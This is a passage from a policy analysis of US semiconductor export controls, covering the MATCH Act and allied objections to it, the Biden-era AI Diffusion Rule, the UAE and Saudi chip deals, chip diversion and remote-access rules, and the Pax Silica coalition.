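Tokyo Electron is the better company to examine because it competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. The share of its sales made in China rose steeply, but so did its American rivals' shares. The combined Chinese sales of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew by about a third between their 2022 and 2024 financial years. They lost some customers, such as YMTC, but sold more to the rest of China. Annual reports don't break sales down by customer, so they don't show how much of Tokyo Electron's growth came from factories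 that American companies couldn't supply.

Servicing gives clearer evidence of unequal treatment. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing in China brings in up to a quarter of a company's income. The allied firms therefore keep a steady business at factories that Lam and Applied Materials had to leave.

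### What controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues measured the cost of controls more broadly in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used a database of business relationships to find American firms that supplied Chinese companies added to U.S. export control lists. They then compared these suppliers with similar American firms before and after each announcement of an addition to the lists.

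The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those that Washington had not listed, perhaps because they feared more listings. Crosignani and colleagues found no evidence that the suppliers made up for this with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

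This last result challenges advocates of a coalition, who often assume that trade lost with China will move to allies. It may not apply to toolmakers, though, because the study covers suppliers of every kind and its data end before the AI boom led chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to order large amounts of equipment. Crosignani and colleagues also did not try to value the security benefit, so their figures cover only the economic effects. The rules hurt toolmakers less than they had feared. Lam warned in October 2022 that the new rules would reduce its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but its sales in China passed their earlier peak within two years.

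### China's chips and its own machines

The controls have not stopped China from making advanced chips. In September 2023 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made with a 7-nanometre-class process. SMIC used DUV machines to make it.

Quantity is the bigger problem for China. CNAS judged in April 2026 that China still could not produce advanced chips at scale, which fits Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output. The EUV ban is a large part of the reason. It is also the control with the fewest gaps, because the Dutch government began withholding the machines before China had bought any. Chinese factories already had many DUV machines when the controls on those began.

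China's toolmakers have grown fast. Sales at Naura, the largest, doubled from about 15 billion yuan in 2022 to 30 billion (roughly $4 billion) in 2024. The controls did not start this growth, since Beijing was subsidising the industry long before them, but they gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers they had previously avoided. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese firms.

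China's progress varies widely by type of machine. In etching and deposition, ChinaTalk considers Chinese technology at or near the level that advanced chips require, though the machines may be slower and too few in number. Lithography is much further behind. Reuters reported, also in December 2025, that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. According to the report, people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing one.

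### How the MATCH Act would work

By 2026 American officials and researchers agreed on three complaints about the allies' rules. The rules still let allied companies sell some older immersion machines to Chinese factories and service machines they could no longer sell. They also let allied companies supply parts to Chinese toolmakers, which helped those firms build replacements.

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* is meant to end all three practices. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, introduced the Senate bill on 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026).

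Both bills ban sales in two ways. The first ban covers sales of certain machines and their components to all of China, and to Russia, Iran and North Korea. It includes every immersion DUV machine, regardless of overlay precision, and tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and making the vertical connections in stacked memory. Officials add other equipment to the list if they find that no hostile country makes a comparable product in sufficient volume, because withholding what China can already make would achieve little. The ban goes well beyond advanced production, since even a Chinese factory making ordinary car chips could no longer buy an immersion machine. Factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt.

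The second ban would stop certain Chinese factories and companies from buying any equipment within the reach of American law. It covers all Chinese factories that make advanced chips, everything belonging to SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or the memory maker CXMT, and all Chinese producers of chipmaking equipment. It also covers subsidiaries and joint ventures of these companies, and firms that have only a research agreement with one of them.

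The same bans cover servicing, which is defined to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even sharing good maintenance practices. For example, an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could not advise SMIC over a video call.

The bills set a timetable for allied governments:

1. Within 60 days of the law taking effect, American officials list the machines and factories that it covers. They start negotiating with every allied country that makes such equipment immediately.
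2. Within 90 days they report to Congress on the talks and on what incentives might help.
3. Within 150 days they tell Congress which allies have adopted controls with the same practical effect.
4. For any ally that has not, the Commerce Department applies the American bans directly to that country's exports. It can do so through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American components that foreign toolmakers need.

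Officials can extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if they certify that the ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps. If an ally adopts matching rules later, Washington can lift the American ones. If the ally then weakens its rules, Washington has to reimpose its own within 60 days.

The House bill leaves the administration less freedom than the Senate bill. Under the House bill, American controls take effect automatically for any ally that has not complied. The Senate bill requires officials to certify, country by country, that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could decline to certify this. The difference could decide whether the controls are ever imposed, although ChinaTalk considers the two versions identical in substance.

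Baumgartner also drafted a softer House version for the Foreign Affairs Committee in late April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | House bill (2 April) | Senate bill (13 April) | House substitute (20 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
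| Treatment of licence applications | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial for exports; a licence for servicing |
| Chinese supply that exempts a machine | "High volume", undefined | Enough for 75% of demand in hostile countries | "High volume", for officials to define |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Named | Not named |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

A presumption of denial still lets officials approve an exceptional sale. The substitute is tougher in other respects. It directs officials to consider controls on individual components, such as optics, lasers and DUV light sources, and to justify any they leave out. The Commerce Department would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the penalties for breaking the rules. Another clause protects American companies by ensuring that the substitute does not require Washington to impose controls that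 allies do not match in practice.

### The case for compelling allies

The sponsors argue mainly from fairness and security. Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American limits are stricter than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). His Democratic cosponsor, Andy Kim, emphasizes diplomacy more. The Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) compares China's chip subsidies to those that made it dominant in solar panels.

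CNAS argues that a ban on chipmaking machines limits what China can produce for much longer than a ban on AI chips, which has to keep working year after year because the chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Allies that share this concern still hesitate because none wants to be the first to give up Chinese customers. A single deadline for all of them would solve this problem, at least in principle, and would also remove the last supplier's reason to hold out.

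CNAS also answers the common objection that controls push China to build its own machines. It argues that China is trying to do that anyway, and that Chinese engineers learn from the foreign machines and technicians in their factories. This argument is persuasive for controls on servicing and components, but weaker for controls on complete machines, because Chinese toolmakers win customers much more easily when those customers can't buy the foreign product.

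### Would a servicing ban work?

Much of the bill's immediate effect depends on servicing. Advanced lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts believe the machines in Chinese factories would stop working within a year without this help.

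ChinaTalk itself doubts it would happen so fast. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and live there. If ASML withdrew, its former employees could keep maintaining the same machines for SMIC, probably for higher pay. Specialists who fly in from the Netherlands for difficult jobs would be harder to replace.

Parts are a more serious weakness. The laser light source in a DUV machine wears out, and replacements normally come from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised copies of many other parts are already on the market, but it is uncertain how well these would perform in advanced production. Chinese machines could eventually replace foreign etching and deposition machines, but ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years if enough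 of the ASML machines failed.

The most likely result is therefore a gradual loss of output, concentrated in lithography, rather than a sudden stop. The effect would also depend on Japan. If Gigaphoton kept selling lasers after Cymer stopped, it would backfill this one component, and the ban would hurt an American factory more than SMIC.

### The allies' objections

The Dutch government already restricts most of the equipment that Washington most wants to keep from China, and its main objection to the MATCH Act is over who sets Dutch export controls. Trade minister Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that each country should be responsible for its own controls, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article that summarizes his letters. In November 2026 the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb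 ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) also cites economic risk as a reason for the rejection.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate from *Het Financieele Dagblad* that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, roughly a quarter of its worldwide sales in 2025. CNAS regards such losses as manageable because chipmakers elsewhere are buying so much equipment. ASML disagrees, and in December it publicly opposed the bill and warned of knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to Boero's *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (2026).

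Other European countries have a stake too. The bill applies to any ally that makes covered equipment or components, and CNAS names Germany, where Zeiss is based. European carmakers also buy many ordinary chips from China, as the 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia showed. A countrywide ban on selling immersion machines to China would eventually reduce the supply of some of these chips.

The European Union has two legal means of retaliating. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws, but it had little effect when Washington restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, because most large European firms left Iran to protect their American business. The Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 is stronger. It allows the EU, if a qualified majority of governments agrees, to respond to economic pressure on a member state with tariffs or limits on trade in services,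 investment and public contracts. European leaders discussed using it in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. Europe could do the most damage by having ASML withhold machines or servicing from American factories, but this would hurt ASML and its other customers almost as much.

An older dispute shows that allies can resist. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the firms to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk points out that European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the earnings of a few companies. It adds that Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, so the bill should not surprise them.

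Japan has been much quieter in public, although the bill would affect Tokyo Electron in much the same way. It has its own reason for caution, because in 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned Tokyo of severe economic retaliation if it tightened equipment controls further. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Beijing has also objected directly to the American bill, calling the planned controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China retaliated, its mineral controls could hurt Japanese and European manufacturers more than American legislators.

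CNAS and ChinaTalk both think the alliances would survive, because relations have already withstood worse, including tariffs and, in ChinaTalk's account, threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. They may be right, but allies could stay in the alliances and still respond as Clayton and colleagues predict, by depending less on American technology.

### American chips for China

The allies' most effective complaint is that Washington has relaxed its own controls while asking them to tighten theirs. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. Licensing began in January 2026.

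The United States wants ASML to stop selling China older machines because SMIC could use them to make AI chips, while Nvidia can sell China finished AI chips that are better than any SMIC makes. This looks odd to the Dutch government. One possible defence is that a chip lasts a few years while a machine keeps producing more. That is a reason to control machines more strictly than chips, but it doesn't explain why the allies should bear most of the cost. CNAS supports the bill but accepts that asking allied firms to forgo Chinese revenue while American firms sell freely is "a hard ask", and it urges Washington to tighten its chip controls as well.

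COCOM had the same trouble in the 1970s. The United States asked for more exceptions to the common embargo than any other member, as Michael Mastanduno recounts in *Economic Containment* (1992), and its allies grew less willing to restrict their own sales.

The AI Overwatch Act, which is moving through Congress together with the MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Washington still licenses sales of the H200, which is a generation older, case by case.

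### Designing out American technology

In the longer run, allied companies might try to escape American jurisdiction by removing American technology from their products, as satellite makers did after 1999. Congress had used the annual defence act to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, after American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Any satellite with a controlled American part then needed Washington's permission to go to China for launch. The French company that became Thales Alenia Space responded by offering satellites it advertised as free of such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

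American manufacturers lost market share in the following decade. Estimates of the loss vary widely, and a slump in orders from telecoms companies also contributed. Congress allowed looser rules from 2013, though not for China. Thales's solution was less complete than advertised. American investigators found controlled components from a US supplier in some of the satellites, and Thales gave up the product line.

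The MATCH Act would be much harder to avoid in this way. The satellite rules applied to American parts, which a European company could replace. The bill covers any foreign machine containing a chip presumed to have been made, even indirectly, with American technology. Hardly any chips are made without it, so ASML's machines would still contain such chips if it replaced Cymer's lasers with Gigaphoton's. That makes the threat credible for now. It also gives Europe, Japan and China a common interest in chip production lines without American equipment, which none of them had much reason to pay for when American technology came with fewer conditions.

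### The defence bill in December 2026

The MATCH Act's sponsors have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act would go into the Senate's version with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The House passed its defence bill that month on a largely party-line vote while the Senate's stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills.

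On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a possible delay. The negotiated text of the defense bill came out that evening and included all three bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). It was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers and President Trump's signature. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

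Negotiators could still change the deadlines and the list of companies in the April versions. If Trump signed in late December, a 150-day deadline would expire in late May 2027 and a 240-day deadline in late August. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have until then to decide whether to write the rules themselves or let Washington write them, and Chinese chipmakers could buy more machines in the meantime.

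## The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf data centre agreements

China's access to chipmaking machines determines how many advanced chips it can make, but Washington also has to decide how many finished chips other countries may buy, and on what terms. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put every country into one of three groups. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, and has since mostly negotiated with individual governments, especially those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

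### Exempt, capped and embargoed countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Exceptions divided countries into three groups.

The exempt group had 18 members besides the United States: ten EU countries, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass the chips on to anyone outside the group. The embargoed group consisted of China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo, where existing restrictions continued. The rule capped the number of chips that each remaining country could import between 2025 and 2027.

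The bureau exempted countries that had safeguards against diversion (the transfer of chips to forbidden users) and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only 15 of the 36 US treaty allies were exempt. The other 21 included Poland, Greece, Portugal, Turkey and the Philippines. Taiwan was exempt although it was not a treaty ally.

Buyers in a capped country had several ways to get chips. The table converts the limits into Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip when officials wrote the rule.

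| Route | Approximate limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | 1,700 chips per buyer per year | The exporter notifies the bureau |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 per country for 2025–2027 | The bureau reviews each application |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 per country for 2025–2027 | The government aligns its export controls and technology security with American policy |
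| National validated operator | 320,000 per company in each country by the end of 2027 | The company meets American security standards |
| Universal validated operator | 7% of the company's total compute in any one country | The company meets the standards and has its headquarters in an exempt country |

Poland shows how the limits worked. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP over three years:

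790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

With Nvidia's newer B200, which is about two and a half times as powerful, Poland would have reached the cap at 20,000 chips. Its three-year allocation was smaller than the 81,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects in Huawei's data centre at Horinger. A single Polish company buying 30,000 H100s would have used 60 per cent of that allocation. Small purchases did not count towards the cap. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) puts the limit for such purchases at 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, enough for a university but not for training a leading model.

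Poland could have hosted many more chips than it could buy. Universal validated operators could place up to a quarter of their compute outside the exempt countries, a limit that still appeared in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations in August 2026. American operators also had to keep at least half their compute in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of two million H100s could have put 500,000 of them in capped countries, including 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times Poland's own cap. The rule therefore let partners have large data centres, as long as trusted companies, most of them American, owned the chips.

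### Why the rule lasted four months

The ranking split the European Union, with 10 members exempt and 17 capped. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* points out that Estonia and Poland were among the democratic allies that faced limits. The split also restricted trade within the EU's single market. A German data centre company could import chips freely, but it could not send them to a Polish company without American permission. It also could not rent a Polish developer enough chips to train one of the most advanced models. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

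Nvidia and Oracle argued that the rule would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had more to gain, since it could have become a universal operator, but it also warned that countries subject to caps would stop relying on American technology. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted to reduce the amount that could be bought without a licence.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration added that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets toward Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

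The bureau also promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025), but no general one followed. The old rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, and for the eighteen months in between, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

### What the Gulf states promised and received

During President Trump's tour of the Gulf that same week, the United States and the UAE agreed on a 5-gigawatt, ten-square-mile AI campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle, and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Reuters reported that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain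 planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

Both governments promised investment in return. The UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. These totals cover many industries besides AI. On security, American companies were to run the campus's data centres, and the UAE agreed to bring its rules on diversion closer to American ones.

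The approach had a precedent under President Biden. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes how his administration supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42 while tightening chip controls. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems as part of that effort.

The Commerce Department authorised the first large chip purchases for the two Gulf companies on 19 November 2025, six months after the tour. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that G42 and Humain could each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. At two and a half H100s per chip, each company's allowance was equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. That is well above what either country could have imported in three years under the Diffusion Rule's ordinary licences, but about a third of G42's reported share for one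 year.

War then put the data centres in danger. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Their services were still disrupted in September, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed its position next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. Reuters later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE planned to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some underground. It could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

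In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face tighter export controls and into a group of close partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). The Emirati government and approved companies can now buy advanced chips without individual licences. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) cautions that the benefit still depends on the item, the buyer and the intended use. The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition.

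By December 2026 the Gulf projects had produced real capacity, though a small part of what the governments had announced.

| Project | Plan | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus | 5,000 MW, with the first 200 MW in 2026 | Two buildings for 200 MW complete, commissioning under way |
| Chips for the UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, as reported | G42 authorised to buy 35,000 in 2025; licence exemptions since July 2026 |
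| Chips for Humain | Several hundred thousand over five years | 35,000 authorised in 2025; a further 84 MW planned with Nvidia |

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the completion of the two buildings on 8 December. They make up 4 per cent of the planned campus. *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (MEED, 2026) reports that Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, has started testing the buildings' equipment before full use and is about to hand over another 100-megawatt site in Ajman. Each GB300 chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so the two buildings' 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips.

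Other Emirati companies are buying chips. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported that Aleria, also based in Abu Dhabi, had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips by August.

The benefits to the United States are harder to identify. Investment pledges on this scale often include projects that companies would have undertaken anyway. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found the American return on the July concessions unclear.

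### The American AI Exports Program

The administration created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 for countries without a deal of their own. Companies form consortia and propose packages that cover most of the AI stack: chips and data centres, data systems, models, security and applications for uses such as health care or farming. They name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need. The Commerce Department selects priority packages, which can then get diplomatic support, loans and guarantees.

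The program is meant to match Chinese companies' ability to sell equipment, finance and services together. It suits countries that can't afford a gigawatt campus and have no chip industry to bargain with. But selection does not exempt a package from export controls, so a buyer may still have to wait for a chip licence. A country that buys every layer from one consortium would also find it harder to change supplier, which conflicts with the goal of AI sovereignty.

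### Does compute abroad strengthen the United States?

Supporters of the Gulf agreements argue that Gulf states have the land, energy and money to add data centres faster than many American communities can. They also argue that supplying these states keeps them on American technology, because they could turn to Huawei and Alibaba if Washington refused.

The first argument depends on whether electricity or chips are in short supply. If American data centres lack electricity, a chip may start work much sooner in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia. If chips are scarce, sending one to Abu Dhabi takes it from an American site without adding to total computing capacity. CNAS's finding that chip production is a binding constraint therefore weakens the argument. According to CEPA, Senate Democrats made the same objection in 2025, saying the deals would deprive American developers of chips they needed at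 home.

It also matters who uses the chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October 2026 plan are for an unnamed American customer. That share adds to an American company's compute even though it is in Saudi Arabia. The rest is closer to an ordinary sale, which earns money for Nvidia and strengthens the buyer.

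The second argument is weak for chips and stronger for the rest of the AI stack. Huawei makes far too few chips to have filled a 5-gigawatt campus, but Chinese cloud services and open-weight models are easier to get. KSL notes that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still operated in the UAE when it signed the American agreement. The agreement therefore did not make the country choose between the United States and China. Much of its appeal to Gulf governments is that they gain an industry to follow oil without giving up trade with China.

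Critics worry about this freedom to deal with both powers. If a host changes sides, American suppliers can refuse repairs and replacements, but they can't take back the chips it already has. American ownership reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the buildings and power supply remain under the host's jurisdiction. The Iranian attacks add a military concern, because the United States now has a strong economic reason to defend the UAE even though no treaty commits it to do so.

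### Diversion and rented chips

Chinese users can gain access to chips in a third country either when someone ships the chips to China or when a Chinese company rents them where they are. A source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smuggling of AI chips ran through countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

In a more recent case, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips was found in Shanghai. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it was a licensed sample that the company had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it got to China is unconfirmed. Such a rack holds only 72 chips, so the case is weak evidence of the scale of smuggling, but it shows that a licence at the point of sale does not guarantee where a chip ends up.

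The largest suspected channel for diverting chips to China is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with reported chip deals worth $12 billion. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that some of those chips may have gone to China.

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting access to chips abroad. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from an American server company to an Indonesian telecoms firm, which had arranged for the Shanghai company INF Tech to use them. Companies had generally treated such arrangements as legal, because export controls apply to moving a chip and the renter never receives one. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy advanced chips wherever they are, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS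 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The subsidiaries could still rent chips from other companies.

The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. The 2,300 chips in Indonesia would exceed it roughly sevenfold.

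An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites, because the rule adds up the compute in data centres that work together as one system. The rule also applies if the owner starts using the chips for a different purpose after buying them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users of shopping and social media services.

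The same rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. This gives them an advantage over local data centre owners, who may also lose Chinese customers. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

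Thailand, a treaty ally, now needs licences, while the UAE, a partner with no defence treaty, won an exemption four months earlier even though smugglers had also used it. Differences in current safeguards may explain this, as may the UAE's investment pledges. The rule is too new to have measurable effects on Chinese developers.

### Published tiers or separate bargains

Published tiers should be more predictable than negotiated deals. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish company could see in January 2025 what it could buy until the end of 2027 and what it had to do to buy more. But an administration can repeal a rule as easily as it can abandon a deal, and this one never fully took effect. The five countries in the November rule had even less warning, because the bureau released it on 16 November without prior public comment and it took effect three days later.

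Trump announced the Gulf agreements within days, but the first large authorisations took six months and the first 200 megawatts took nineteen months. A rule takes longer to write, but it then applies to every country at once. Under the Diffusion Rule, small orders would have needed only a notification. Officials can't negotiate a UAE-style agreement with a hundred governments, and those with less money to offer would probably wait longest.

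Bargaining gives Washington more leverage over each country. The Diffusion Rule's tiers could reward better security with more chips, but they did not bring in investment. But the UAE also had leverage, as a rich buyer in a region where the United States wanted partners, and it got better terms than many allies would have had under the rule.

This flexibility has a drawback if, as in Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant supplier gains by committing in advance to ask for less. Published tiers could provide such a commitment if they lasted. The UAE's new status is a step in that direction because it turns part of a private bargain into a public rule, but Washington has not offered most of the countries capped by the Diffusion Rule anything comparable.

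## Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition

With Pax Silica, the Trump administration is trying to organise its partners as a group, rather than through agreements between two governments like the Gulf chip deals. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025, two months after China widened its rare earth controls. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon, and echoes the Pax Romana.

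### The founding declaration

Countries join by signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a text of about 500 words. It names eight areas in which they hope to work together: applications, frontier models, communication networks, chips and compute, advanced manufacturing, transport, minerals refining and energy. These cover nearly the whole AI stack, though chipmaking equipment, to which American allies contribute most, is not listed separately and presumably falls under chips or manufacturing.

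The commitments are loose. Signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" ways to secure supplies and "intend" to strengthen their cooperation. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect investors from overcapacity and dumping. Western governments usually make those complaints about Chinese industry, although the signatories don't mention China. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also favour cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government to decide what its own companies may export.

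The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The declaration also creates no budget, staff, voting procedure or penalty. If China stopped selling gallium to South Korea, Japan would have no duty to share its stock, or even to attend a meeting about the problem. The earlier supply chain agreement that the Biden administration negotiated with 13 Indo-Pacific countries, in force since February 2024, went further by setting up a network that members can convene in a crisis.

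However, countries can join a loose declaration quickly. In the Dutch opinion article *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in*, De Leeuw and Rezvani point out that the Dutch parliament did not have to approve the declaration because it is not a treaty. They object that the Netherlands therefore joined with hardly any debate, and they believe that membership conflicts with the country's aim of digital autonomy.

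### From seven signatories to 25

Seven countries signed at the launch: the United States, four of its treaty allies (Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea) and two partners, Israel and Singapore. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, and the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) both give this list. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* instead lists Israel with the Netherlands and the UAE among the countries that took part without signing. The table shows the main additions since then.

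| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| Before the June 2026 summit | Finland, Sweden |
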